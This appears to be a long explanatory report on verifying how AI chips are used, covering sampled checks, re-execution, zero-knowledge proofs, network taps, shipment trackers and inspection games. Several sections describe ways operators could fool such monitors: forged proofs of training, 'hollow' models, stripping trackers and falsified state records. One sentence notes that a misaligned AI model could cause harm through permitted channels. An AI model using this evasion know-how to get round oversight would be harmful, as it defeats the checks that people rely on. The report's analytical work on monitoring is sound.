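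MIRI gives the example of 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. If a monitor makes 3,000 checks in a day and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the day's work, the output of 200 chips, was false. If it repeats this every day for a year and finds nothing, the limit on the yearly average falls to about 0.0003%, or less than the output of one chip.

All this depends on the operator being unable to predict which segments the monitor will check. Otherwise it can falsify all the others, and P falls to zero however large n is. The same happens if the operator can delay its commitments until after the segments are chosen. Two states that distrust each other can choose the segments together. Each commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the segments. This also stops the monitor from picking segments to hunt for trade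 secrets.

### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among many circuits, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token (a word or fragment of a word) a language model writes, and Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that one changed token changes every later one.

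One solution is to accept near matches. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's intermediate values for every 32 tokens. The method made no errors in its tests and tolerated different chip types and orders of arithmetic. But with any tolerance, an informed operator can make changes small enough to pass, for example to smuggle out information.

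The other solution is to reproduce the original order exactly. Naci Cankaya, who wrote the MIRI design mentioned at the end of the previous section, would have operators record the chip model, the AI model's parameters, how they divided the work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment during inference. With these records, a different kind of chip can imitate the original arithmetic. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, though his program isn't yet optimised for speed.

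### Early proofs of training

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies re-execution to training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. A checker re-runs some of the intervals and accepts the results if they are close enough to the saved copies. To save effort, the checker concentrates on the intervals in which the model changed most. This selection rule uses no secret, so a dishonest developer who has read it knows which intervals must be correct.

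In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed that forging a proof could take less computation than producing an honest one. A year later, Fang and colleagues, who included some of the check's original authors, found forgeries that took even less computation and worked against more versions of the check. They concluded that nobody could design a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

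Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023. Developers commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data, and the checker relies on models briefly fitting examples better just after training on them. The method caught all the forgeries published by then, but small additions of undeclared data remained hard to detect. Baker and colleagues still list as an open problem code and data designed to fool checks that rerun only part of a computation.

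### Proving something without showing it

Re-execution exposes the operator's data to another machine, even if nothing leaves the building. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they try to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution that both sides can know in full.

The inspector starts with a reference warhead that is probably genuine, for instance one the inspector picked at random from a deployed missile. The host then presents other warheads for comparison. A beam of neutrons passes through each one to a set of detectors. The raw counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly gives each detector a starting count. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the host sets that detector to 700 in advance. Every genuine warhead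 then brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets 400 neutrons through to that detector brings it to 1,100.

The host could try to hide the fake by setting the detector to 600. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors goes with which warhead. If the doctored set is used on the reference warhead, it shows 900. With two sets, the host has an even chance of escaping detection once, but only about one chance in 1,000 of doing so ten times in a row. The host only has to keep the starting counts secret, and the inspector the random choice, so neither needs to hide the method. The method cannot check warheads that the host never presents.

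A zero-knowledge proof can convince a monitor that a committed model produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the model's parameters. Roughly, the operator encodes the intermediate values of the computation in polynomials, and the monitor tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if there are p possible points, a false claim passes one test with a probability of at most d/p. Solberg's system, Sable, has about 2^124 possible points, so if d were 1,000, the probability would be below one in 10^34.

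Checking the polynomial at random points works much better than sampling segments, which can easily miss a single false one. The encoding spreads one false value over almost the whole polynomial, so checking nearly any random point reveals it. The operator can calculate the random points itself by hashing everything it has already committed to, and anyone can check the proof later.

### What a proof costs now

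In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a computation on 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one newer chip to prove the computation for 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters. Solberg estimates that this proof costs 6.4 cents, though it takes 50 times as long as the computation.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) treats the cost of generating proofs as the main obstacle. That is right for a company that wants to attach a proof to every answer, but a monitor needs far fewer proofs. At Solberg's price, 3,000 proofs a day would cost about $190 and fully occupy four chips.

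Other obstacles now matter more for sampling. Sable's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so the operator has to serve that version to its users. That version's top-ranked next token matched the original model's in 86.3% of cases. A sequence of about 32,000 tokens exceeded the chip's memory. Sable's proofs are also not yet zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's parameters. At 3,000 proofs a day, that would take about a week.

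FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the model's parameters and works on a model with 400 billion of them. According to *Maverick* (2026), FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove a single token after a 1,024-token prompt. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove ordinary inference without first converting its values to whole numbers, but a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

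Proofs of training are less mature. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports certifying the outcome of training in less time than earlier systems needed for one training step of a much smaller model. But its benchmarks used synthetic numbers, so they don't show how well it would work on a real training run.

### A valid proof from a hollow model

A proof of inference shows that the output is correct for the model the operator committed to, but not how much computation the operator did to produce it. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) demonstrate this in *Hollow-LLM Attack* with large models whose secret parameters make them behave exactly like much smaller ones. The operator can run the small model and still produce valid proofs for the large one.

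In the test, the declared model had twice as many layers as the small model inside it and was twice as wide. A genuine model of the declared size took 3.1 times as long as the small model to generate each token, while the hollow model took no longer than the small one. The proofs required about the same resources for the genuine and hollow models, so resource use did not distinguish them.

Gong and colleagues mainly address customers who pay for a large model and get a small one. For a monitor, the bigger problem is the spare capacity this creates. Suppose an operator's declared work appears to fill 90% of its chips' time but takes only 1/3.1 as long. It then fills 29%, leaving 71% for hidden work rather than the apparent 10%. A hollow model would also undermine the power bound from the second section, which re-execution tightens, because that bound assumes the declared work really ran.

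The operator could also prove that its parameters aren't mostly zeros, but Gong and colleagues expect that it could get around any such test. They suggest unexpected test questions and secure hardware as partial remedies. The attack works only while the parameters are secret, so a monitor could prevent it by accepting proofs only for models that inspectors had already examined. Re-running the computation on a machine that can read the parameters would also help.

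### A design with network taps

Cankaya's working draft, which he posted on the forum LessWrong to attract criticism, combines commitments, sampling and re-execution in a system for two rival states. The system is meant to check that the operator runs only approved models, and only for permitted uses. The draft assumes that each state controls its own companies and is among the best in the world at hacking.

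The operator groups its chips into units of a few hundred, and each unit communicates with the outside only through tapped cables. At each tap, a splitter made of two fused glass fibres copies the light, and a simple device hashes the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes such a device. The monitor receives the hashes and the operator keeps the data.

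The operator may fear that the tap is a spying device. It therefore gets a copy of everything the tap sends and recalculates the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving. It also retransmits the signal through its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. The monitor gets a copy of the retransmission to check that the operator hasn't changed it.

Later, the monitor picks some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers in its own data centre. According to Cankaya, three decades of work on electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust produced only extremely simple chips. His design therefore uses at least three small clusters from different suppliers: one trusted by the operator, one by the monitor and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the computation and screens it for forbidden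 uses, and no result leaves unless the clusters' results match.

The fast chips in these clusters don't have to be trustworthy. A much simpler device gives them the inputs but not the output the operator claimed, then compares their output with the claimed one. A corrupted chip can't fake a match because it doesn't have the claimed output.

An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. A different output, or a disagreement between clusters, leads to an investigation. If there are no problems, the monitor may learn only which hashes passed.

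In theory, the design holds up fairly well against an operator that knows how it works. Cankaya grants that an attacker could practise in secret on a copy of the system, but it would still have to get past every layer at once, on every attempt. The monitor can also recheck old records with newer software, so an operator that fools today's screening program could still be caught later.

### What the commenters said

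One commenter argued that exact re-execution requires all software to behave identically each time, that any update could break this, and that the burden would drive serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that the main inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the state left by earlier steps. The monitor can re-run a step only if the operator saved that state, which can exceed ten terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready.

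False alarms are a more serious problem. The design uses AI programs to judge whether work was permitted, and they will sometimes be wrong. With 11,000 checks a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, investigators would have to look into 11 innocent cases every day. Commenters pointed out that a cheating operator could hide among these cases and wait for the monitor to stop taking alarms seriously. The draft mentions this danger but does not specify how to investigate alarms. False alarms are less of a problem with simple rules, such as a list of approved models, because a program can check those exactly.

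Another commenter noted that the design considers only cheating by humans. A misaligned AI model could do harm through permitted channels even if every hash matched, and the threat of sanctions might not deter it.

### Signatures that have to last

The taps sign their hashes, and monitoring hardware may stay in place for a decade, so its signatures have to resist attacks that nobody has found yet. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which the American signature standard ML-DSA is based on. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, finds that the attack doesn't threaten the standard at present. Even against the smallest version, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more computation than older attacks need. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and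 advises designers to choose the highest security level they can, combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, and make each scheme quick to replace. Replacing a scheme would be difficult on chips with a permanent public key. The commitments rely on hashes, which these results don't affect. If the monitor has kept the hashes it received, even a complete break of the signatures wouldn't let the operator rewrite its old records.

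### What the log leaves out

One commenter objected that Cankaya's design also needs reliable chip tracking, because a government could build data centres the monitor doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed and called this a very important problem that his draft doesn't try to solve.

The methods in this section can show that an operator did its declared work as declared, but they can't detect undeclared work, because f in the sampling formula is a share of the declared segments only. Suppose an operator declares 200,000 chips and runs another 10,000 in secret. If every declared segment is accurate, the monitor will find no false segment however many it checks, and the secret chips can do 10^25 operations in about a month. The same is true if those 10,000 chips are in the declared data centre and the operator lists them as idle.

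Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared work as a separate task, and divide it into work at known data centres and work at hidden ones:

| What the monitor wants to establish | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran as declared | Commitments and random checks, with re-execution or proofs |
| Known chips did nothing else | Limits on spare power, memory and network traffic |
| There are no other chips | Production records, inspections, searches for hidden sites |

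For the second task, Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of that data. A machine can read its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds, but fetching the data from another machine takes one or two microseconds. Fast answers would show that the random data filled the memory, leaving no room for a hidden job. But the test interrupts honest work for tens of minutes, or for hours if the monitor also fills the storage drives, and its result applies only to the time of the test. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably tell one server's memory from another's.

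A monitor can also make hidden work less useful by limiting how much information leaves the building. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes sending all traffic through a device that the monitor controls, then testing how well permitted computations predict randomly chosen outputs. Better predictions leave less room for hidden results. This limit would hinder hidden training much more than hidden inference. If only 1,000 bits a second remained unexplained, sending out a secretly trained model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years, but the same rate could carry roughly 60 tokens a second, enough for a secret conversation with a model.

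For the third task, the monitor has to rely on factories, customs records and satellite images. In the chip-balance example, even perfect proofs from every declared chip wouldn't lower the alarm threshold of about 12,000 missing chips.

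## When does keeping a monitoring method secret help?

Random checks on committed records work just as well when the operator knows their design. A power classifier or a rule for flagging shipments can become much less effective once the operator knows about it, so a monitor that has a good one may prefer to keep it secret. A monitor can hide that a method exists, how it works, or when and where it will be used. The table compares these three kinds of secrecy in chip-shipment tracking and tax audits.

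| What is secret | Tracked shipments | Tax audits | What the monitor needs after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the method exists | Agents hide trackers among servers | Nothing: the tax authority announces it | A different method |
| How it works | Size, signal and hiding place of the tracker | The scoring formula | A new design or formula |
| When or where the monitor uses it | Which shipments carry a tracker | Which returns come up in a random draw | Another draw |

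A random choice of when and where to check works like a cryptographic key, because the monitor can make a new choice after every use.

### Trackers among the servers

On 13 August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of AI servers they thought were likely to be diverted to China. The story, which The Citizen published as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, relies on two people with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the server supply chain. The authorities used trackers only on selected shipments already under investigation.

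The trackers were usually in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. The supply-chain sources didn't know who had installed them or where on the route. BIS usually takes part in such operations, and agents sometimes get a judge's warrant, which makes it easier to use the tracker's data in a criminal case.

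The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment, and the Commerce Department didn't respond. Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. Super Micro said it doesn't disclose its security practices. Nvidia at first declined to comment, but a later version of the story, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation, 2025), quotes it as saying it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products. That is compatible with the report, which doesn't say that Nvidia installed the trackers.

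### The smugglers were already looking

Smugglers largely knew about the trackers in servers before Reuters revealed them to the public. Two China-based resellers of restricted chips told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers.

Court papers also describe an alleged smuggler being told to check for trackers. Federal agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions in El Monte, California, and prosecutors accuse them of illegally exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. According to an affidavit, an unnamed co-conspirator sent Yang a message about servers containing Nvidia's H200 that said, "Pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it."

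The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* announced the arrests ahead of a hearing scheduled for 12 August, and said that agents had searched the company's office and seized the defendants' phones the week before. The affidavit was already on file by then, so the message must be older than the Reuters story.

The general method had been public for much longer, at least to anyone who followed export prosecutions. Reuters found a court decision about a 1985 case in which customs agents with a warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. By 2025 the remaining secret was which shipments had trackers and where they were, and the person who wrote to Yang evidently didn't know that.

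Even this limited secret makes some extra work for smugglers. If one shipment in 20 has a tracker and smugglers can't tell which, they have to search 20 shipments for every tracker that agents plant, and open the servers as well as the boxes. But a warning to search carefully also suggests that fear of trackers led the alleged smugglers to take precautions rather than stop.

No published figures show whether trackers worked less well after August 2025. Reuters couldn't find out how often agents had used them, and there is no public count of trackers planted, trackers found or diversions they exposed, so d₀ and d₁ are unknown. Even in the ALX case, the Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention a tracker that worked. It describes export records, messages on the phones, and payments from Hong Kong and China when the supposed customers were in Singapore and Malaysia.

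Smuggling continued. The Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes arrests in November and December 2025, and Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reports that American officials had found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. Neither development is much evidence about trackers, since smuggling could have grown for many other reasons.

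Smugglers may also defeat a tracker without looking for it. In the Super Micro case, the Department of Justice alleges that a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes. Whatever the reason, this would have left behind any tracker in the original packaging, but not one inside a server. According to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, thieves of data-centre equipment already fake GPS signals, so a tracker that relies on GPS could report the wrong place even if nobody finds it.

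### A known rate and an unknown date

Secret timing is the easiest of these secrets to analyse, because game theorists have studied it since the arms-control talks of the 1960s. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field and shows how an inspector can benefit from announcing a strategy and committing to it. An inspection scheme should ideally induce legal behaviour (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996, *Inspection games in arms control*), so an inspector who never catches anyone may be doing very well.

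In the invented example below, a monitor decides each month whether to visit a data centre, and a visit always exposes any violation. The first number in each cell is the monitor's payoff and the second is the operator's.

| | Operator complies | Operator cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor stays away | 0, 0 | −50, +20 |
| Monitor visits | −2, 0 | −20, −80 |

A visit costs the monitor 2. Catching a violation is better for the monitor than missing it, but not as good as having no violation at all. If the monitor visits with probability p, cheating gives the operator an average of

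20(1 − p) − 80p = 20 − 100p,

which is negative when p is above 20%. So the monitor can announce that it will visit in 21% of months, chosen at random. Cheating then costs the operator 1 a month on average, and a rational operator complies. The monitor pays only for its visits, an average of 0.42 a month. The operator knows the rate, the method and the penalty, and lacks only the dates.

The announcement has to be binding. Once the operator complies, the monitor can save money by skipping visits, and an operator that expects this will cheat. Without a binding commitment, the game settles at an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own behaviour. The monitor visits 20% of the time and the operator cheats 6.25% of the time. The monitor's average loss is then 3.125 a month, more than seven times its loss with a binding announcement, although it makes almost the same number of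 visits. This agrees with a general result in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) that a player who can commit to a random strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game without commitment.

A monitor could use the commitments described in the previous section to make its promise checkable. It would draw the year's dates in January, send the operator a hash of the list, and reveal the list in December. The operator could then confirm that the monitor had kept to the list. But if the list leaked in January, the operator could cheat in every month without a visit and gain 20 each time.

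Secret inspection dates can't guarantee complete surprise, because inspectors need visas, flights and someone to let them in. With a day's notice, an operator can stop a hidden training run but can't move 10,000 chips out of a building. Secret dates therefore work better for finding hardware than for finding software, unless the operator has already committed to logs that it can't rewrite.

### When the operator can count the visits

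Many agreements allow a fixed number of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends Melvin Dresher's model of this situation, in which the inspector has fewer visits than there are time periods and the inspected party keeps count of the visits. If the inspector commits to the best random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as visits remain, but nothing in the model stops it from cheating after the last one.

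Deciding independently each month whether to visit avoids this, because a visit in March doesn't change the chance of one in April. But the monitor can't know in advance how many visits it will make. At a 21% chance each month, it would average about 2.5 visits a year, with a 6% chance of making none. A treaty that capped visits at three a year to limit disruption to the operator would bring the problem back, because after the third visit the operator would know that no more were coming that year.

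In the model, the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on which violations the other side intends or how much it would gain from them, which helps a monitor that knows little about its target.

In the simple monthly game, the inspection rate needed for deterrence is the operator's gain from a violation divided by the sum of that gain and its loss if caught. With a gain of 20 and a loss of 80, the rate is 20%. If the loss were only 5, the monitor would have to visit 80% of the time. If visits expose only half of all violations, the required rate in the first example doubles to 40%. Keeping the visit dates secret doesn't make up for an inspection that dummy servers can fool.

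Penalties are a particular problem between rival states. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between two governments. Each government would most like to advance while the other pauses, followed by both pausing, both racing, and pausing alone. In the model, a late breakout can't be undone or punished afterward, so monitoring that detects it too late doesn't deter it.

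In an example with invented values, the four outcomes are worth 10, 6, 2 and 0, and a timely discovery merely returns both countries to the race. If p is the chance of timely discovery, cheating yields an average of 10(1 − p) + 2p, which is less than the 6 from restraint only if p is above 50%. The required rate is this high because a violator who is caught loses only the difference between restraint and a race. According to the paper, this difference, here 4, also limits what each country will pay for verification.

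### What tax authorities hide

Tax audits have combined a secret scoring rule with a secret random draw for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tells taxpayers that a computer scores their returns and that a high score makes an audit more likely, but it doesn't publish the formula. In 1981, after researchers had gone to court for data behind the formula, Congress changed the law to let the IRS withhold how it selects returns if disclosure would seriously harm enforcement.

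The IRS also audits some returns at random and uses the results to update the formula. Someone who has worked out the formula can lower their score, but they can still be picked at random. The random audits also reveal kinds of cheating that the formula misses, which the IRS couldn't find by auditing only suspicious returns.

A secret formula for selecting audits is fairly hard to discover because taxpayers get so little feedback. If the IRS audits 0.4% of returns, an accountant with 1,000 clients sees about four audits a year and can't tell which were random, which makes the system hard to probe, in Swire's terms.

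The secret formula probably explains only a small part of why people pay, though. The IRS estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1% of wages, which employers report separately and withhold tax from, and about 55% of income that nobody else reports. The formula is secret in both cases. People whose income nobody else reports may differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that independent records matter much more than uncertainty about the scoring. In compute monitoring, the nearest equivalent is a record kept by someone other than the operator, such as an honest cloud provider's bill.

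### What secrecy buys

Keeping a method secret takes little effort. A tracker is cheap compared with a server that sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and agents can use one on a shipment next week without waiting for a new chip design or an act of Congress.

Secrecy also helps to catch careless violators, and there may be many of them. But a monitor that counts the violators it catches, rather than the chips, can overestimate how well its method works. For example, 80 careless smugglers might each move one load of chips while 20 careful ones each move ten. A monitor that catches 60% of the careless smugglers and 5% of the careful ones would catch 49 of the 100 smugglers but only 58 of the 280 loads, or 21%.

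The best argument for secrecy is that it delays countermeasures. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully during the 1960s while hiding that it could. American leaders feared that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter if they found out. A compute monitor could likewise benefit from a detector that works for only three years, if an agreement is most fragile during those years or engineers are using them to build something better.

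### What secrecy costs

In the submarine case, a spy ring told the Soviets about the tracking, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the capability. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each of 50 people independently has a 1% chance of leaking a method in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 39%. At least seven people knew enough about the trackers to discuss them with Reuters.

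Restricting a secret to fewer people lowers this risk but makes the method harder to use well. Green and Long report that many participants in classified war games have no access to secret programmes and have to trust that these will work. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's later work in *Article Review 145*, adds that a completely hidden weapon is likely to perform badly if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. A detector that only a few officials may see has the same weakness, because it doesn't get the kind of outside testing that exposed Clipper's short check.

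Evidence from a secret method is also hard to use as proof, because presenting it can expose the method. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. Green and Long think the release was acceptable because the ability to intercept such traffic wasn't unique and the Soviets would have been slow and reluctant to change their communications. The choice is harder for a monitor whose only evidence comes from a method that operators could easily evade once they knew about it. The monitor must either accuse the operator and lose the method, or keep the method and leave the violation unchallenged.

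### Hidden functions and the H20

The inspected party may also refuse equipment that it suspects has hidden functions. In July 2025, soon after the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to ask about possible backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulators were concerned about "tracking and positioning" functions. They had some basis for asking, since American politicians had by then proposed making location verification compulsory.

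Nvidia replied in English and Chinese with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denies that its chips contain any of the three and asks policymakers not to require them. Reber argues that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and cites the Clipper chip as a warning. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He accepts software that monitors chips with the user's knowledge and consent.

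This argument is strong against secret controls but weaker against a published function that only answers pings. Such a function adds code that could contain flaws, as Hoefer warned, but it can't switch off a chip, and the owner knows it is there. Nvidia's later tracking programme for overseas cloud companies fits Reber's distinction in that customers know about it, though their consent means less when participation is compulsory.

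China still urged companies to avoid the H20 after the denial, according to the Hoover Institution's *China Urges Firms to Avoid Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Ends Ban*. No public evidence shows that the chip had a hidden tracking function, but a press statement can't prove that it didn't. The Reuters story appeared within weeks. A customer who finds a tracker inside a server may not care much whether the manufacturer or a customs agent put it there. A hidden tracker that catches one smuggler can therefore make honest buyers suspicious of every later shipment, including those with openly declared monitoring functions.

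Treaty monitoring equipment probably can't have any hidden functions, because a state won't knowingly install a rival's equipment in its data centres unless it can examine what the equipment does. This is why Cankaya's network taps give the operator a copy of everything they send. Intelligence agencies can still monitor data centres from outside without the state's permission.

### Reveal or conceal

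Secrecy has another drawback if the monitor wants to prevent violations as well as discover them, because a method can't deter people who don't know about it. Green and Long illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but hasn't yet told anyone.

In the inspection game, if the monitor secretly visits in 21% of months but the operator believes that nobody ever visits, the operator cheats. The monitor's average monthly loss is then 0.79 × 50 + 0.21 × 20 = 43.7, compared with 0.42 if it announces the same visit rate and the operator believes it. The secret programme catches more violations because the operator commits more of them.

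Revealing a capability can also destroy it. Green and Long (2019) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states decide whether to reveal a capability mainly by how unique it is and how well the adversary could respond. A state is more likely to reveal something that others could duplicate, or that the adversary would struggle to counter. Their main evidence is a long case study of American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War. Their earlier essay gives an example of concealment, an alleged American programme called Canopy Wing to disrupt Soviet command systems. The Soviets could apparently have fixed the weakness it exploited fairly easily, so the United States kept it secret.

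In compute monitoring, these two considerations favour openness about satellite images of cooling equipment, because several groups can analyse the images and an operator would have to redesign or relocate a data centre to respond. They favour secrecy about the exact weakness in an operator's disguise that a classifier exploits, because the operator might fix it in an afternoon. For hidden trackers, the considerations conflict. Shipping records and pings can also reveal diversion, which favours openness, but anyone with basic tools can look for the trackers, which favours secrecy.

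A monitor can reveal what it is able to do while keeping the details secret. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft were effective while allegedly feeding them false information about how stealth worked. According to Green and Long, the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure in 1988. Holmes recommends showing what a system can do while withholding the technical details. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* studies the choice of what to reveal through cases that include the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. A customs service could similarly confirm that it tracks shipments without describing the trackers or saying which shipments it tracks.

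The false information is a poor model for a regulator or treaty body. Rivals expect each other's air forces to lie, but a treaty member that catches the inspectorate lying about its instruments has a good excuse to stop cooperating. Withholding details doesn't carry the same risk if the rules publicly list which details the inspectorate may withhold.

Whether publishing the mechanism weakens deterrence depends on how many violations the monitor would still catch. Suppose the monitor in the inspection game visits half the time, and a visit catches 90% of violations by uninformed operators. Its monthly chance of catching a cheat is 45%. If operators who know the method can reduce the 90% catch rate to 60%, the monthly chance falls to 30%. That is still above the 20% needed for deterrence, so the monitor can publish. If they can reduce the catch rate to 30%, the monthly chance falls to 15%,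 which is too low to deter cheating. The monitor then has to visit more than two-thirds of the time, improve the inspection, or keep the mechanism secret for as long as it can.

If an operator would cheat at any realistic penalty, no announcement will deter it, so the monitor gains nothing by revealing a method that the operator could learn to evade.

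## How much does combining signals add when the operator knows all of them?

If three signals each detect 60% of violations and fail independently, all three miss the same violation only 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so together they detect 93.6%. But if each signal has a false-alarm rate of 1% and the monitor investigates every alarm, the combined false-alarm rate is about 3%. The monitor could investigate only when at least two signals raise an alarm, which would cut false alarms to about 0.03% but reduce detection to 65%.

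The 93.6% figure holds only if the signals fail independently, but an informed operator looks for one measure that defeats all of them. Suppose the operator finds one in 20% of cases, and in the rest each signal independently misses 25% of violations. Each signal alone still detects 60%, but the three together detect only 79%. Adding more signals that the same measure defeats can't raise this above 80%. To find out how much a combination detects, a monitor therefore needs a test team that attacks all the signals at once, rather than testing each one separately and multiplying the miss rates.

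### One choice that weakens many signals

The simplest measure of this kind is to build small, which makes satellites, drones, power records and insiders all less useful at once, although they detect different things. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared how well detection methods work on sites of different sizes. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site a tenth that size can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and its power draw is hard to distinguish from that of other businesses. A site a hundredth that size fits in a 12-metre container. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who could report them.

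Extra signals also add nothing if they all cover a route the operator doesn't take. Suppose three signals together detect 93.6% of violations at declared sites, but the monitor has only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site. An operator that knows this will build a hidden site, so the chance of catching it is 30%. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a monitoring system by its weakest part, though they note that an operator might also split a violation among several routes. Extra measurements cut the power bound on hidden work from 1.16 to 0.059, but only for a chip the monitor could already meter.

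Nuclear monitors face a similar imbalance. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concludes that international safeguards should detect any significant diversion from declared stocks, and treats undeclared weapons as a separate problem.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several safeguards at once, such as a flood that disables both the main pump and its backup. In compute monitoring, that event could be the theft of a signing key. If a chip uses one key to sign its ping replies, firmware report and activity log, an operator that extracts the key can forge all three. A class break would extend this to every similar chip. A sealed power meter would still work, because it doesn't use the key.

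Signals can also fail together because they come from the same company. Nvidia could give a monitor its sales records, lists of serial numbers, surveys of customers' sites and location data from Fleet Intelligence, but one dishonest manager with enough authority might be able to falsify several of the four. A memory maker's sales count is a better second source because it comes from a separate company.

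### When the state keeps the records

A regulator investigating a company can check electricity bills, customs declarations and cloud invoices against each other, because separate organisations keep them and each would take a risk by lying for the company. But a state concealing its own compute build-up can tell the utility to record a data centre as a steelworks, the customs office to leave out the chips, and the cloud company to invent customers. The three records will then agree because the same officials decided what went into them.

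That agreement can mislead the monitor. Suppose one state in ten is cheating, and the monitor believes it has three independent records with the detection and false-alarm rates given above. If none of them raises an alarm, the monitor will estimate the chance of cheating at about 0.7%. But if cheating states control all three records, the absence of alarms is almost no evidence of compliance, and the chance is still about 10%.

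Baker and colleagues warn that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users might all work together under a government's direction. Many standard security methods wouldn't apply in that case, because they depend on at least some of these parties being trustworthy.

The Soviet Union hid its nuclear weapons complex this way. *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes ten closed cities that the government built in dense forest deep inside the country and left off its maps. Foreign analysts could not have found them by comparing official Soviet maps.

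A monitor needs records that the state can't edit. If a state removes imported chips from its customs statistics, it still has to explain the records of the exporting country, the foreign foundry and the memory maker. But those records don't cover chips that the state makes itself. Satellites are also outside the state's control. By contrast, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a monitor needs access to the state's airspace to use drones, and the cooperation of its utilities to use power records.

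The size of a build-up limits how much a state can hide by falsifying records. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project with the computing power of 27 million H100s would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have taken around five years to build. A determined government could probably build faster, but it couldn't alter other countries' satellite images of the plants.

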